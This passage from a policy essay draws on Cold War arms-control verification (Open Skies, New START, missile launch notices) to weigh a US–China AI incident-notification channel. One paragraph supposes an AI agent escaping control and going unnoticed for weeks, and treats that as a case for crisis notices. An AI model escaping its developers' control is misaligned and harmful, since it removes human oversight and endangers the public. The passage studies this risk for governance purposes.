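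The Open Skies Treaty was a version of Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection. The United States left because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them in NATO, to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington, and left as well when it did not get that guarantee. A verification channel for AI that included American allies would raise the same question of whether they would share their data with Washington.

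New START's limits lasted longer than its verification measures. After Russia suspended its participation, the State Department found that Russia "did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", but that it might at times in 2024 have deployed slightly too many warheads. American officials relied on satellites and other intelligence, which they can use to count missile silos far better than they could count the operations in an AI training run.

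In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START limits for another year without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials now want a treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. China says it will not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

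Washington had begun to see both missile treaties as inadequate, partly because of a country that had never signed them. A US–China agreement on AI could also come to seem inadequate if a third country came close to the frontier.

### What lasted, and why

Cold War rivals built verification while preparing to destroy each other, and kept some of it going when relations were bad. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate never ratified the second agreement on long-range missiles, signed in 1979, but both governments mostly observed its limits until 1986. The Federation of American Scientists credits the practice of keeping nuclear talks separate from other disputes. Russia now rejects that practice. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has complained that it lets Washington pick the issues it cares about and set aside those that matter to Moscow. China's suspension of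 talks in 2024 suggests a similar view.

The timing of the Cold War agreements fits the reasoning about leaders and followers, though this is only one rivalry. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons and could accept a warning line without giving up its advantage. They first limited long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. If AI follows the same course, limits may have to wait until neither side expects a decisive lead, and by then AI may be much more dangerous.

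The launch notices under the 1988 agreement nearly ended in late March 2023, when Ryabkov said that Moscow had halted all information exchanges under New START, including warnings of missile tests. A day later he clarified that Russia would keep announcing the tests under the older agreement, as Isachenkov reported in *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that Russia would also keep to New START's main limits voluntarily. The Sarmat test came three months after New START expired, and the Kremlin said Russia had given notice as usual.

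Several features probably helped the launch notices survive. They had their own agreement, so Moscow could suspend the larger treaty without affecting them. They require no base visits, and they disclose launches that American satellites would see anyway. Because an unannounced missile might look like an attack, stopping the notices would have endangered Russia too, which made stopping them a poor bargaining tool.

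A notice that an AI agent had escaped would share some of these features. It could come from an office separate from the trade talks, would require no inspectors, and would protect the sender from retaliation for something it had not intended. But the other side can see a missile launch within minutes, while an escaped agent might go unnoticed for weeks, so a government could be more tempted to wait and hope it never has to send a notice.

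Widening a notice system later may be difficult. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked states to give at least a day's warning before launching long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Even this request left out cruise missiles such as Burevestnik. Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal baseless, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that the ministry did not consider it addressed to Russia. Washington and Beijing still have to define an AI incident for their own line, and whatever they leave out of the first definition may stay out for a long time.
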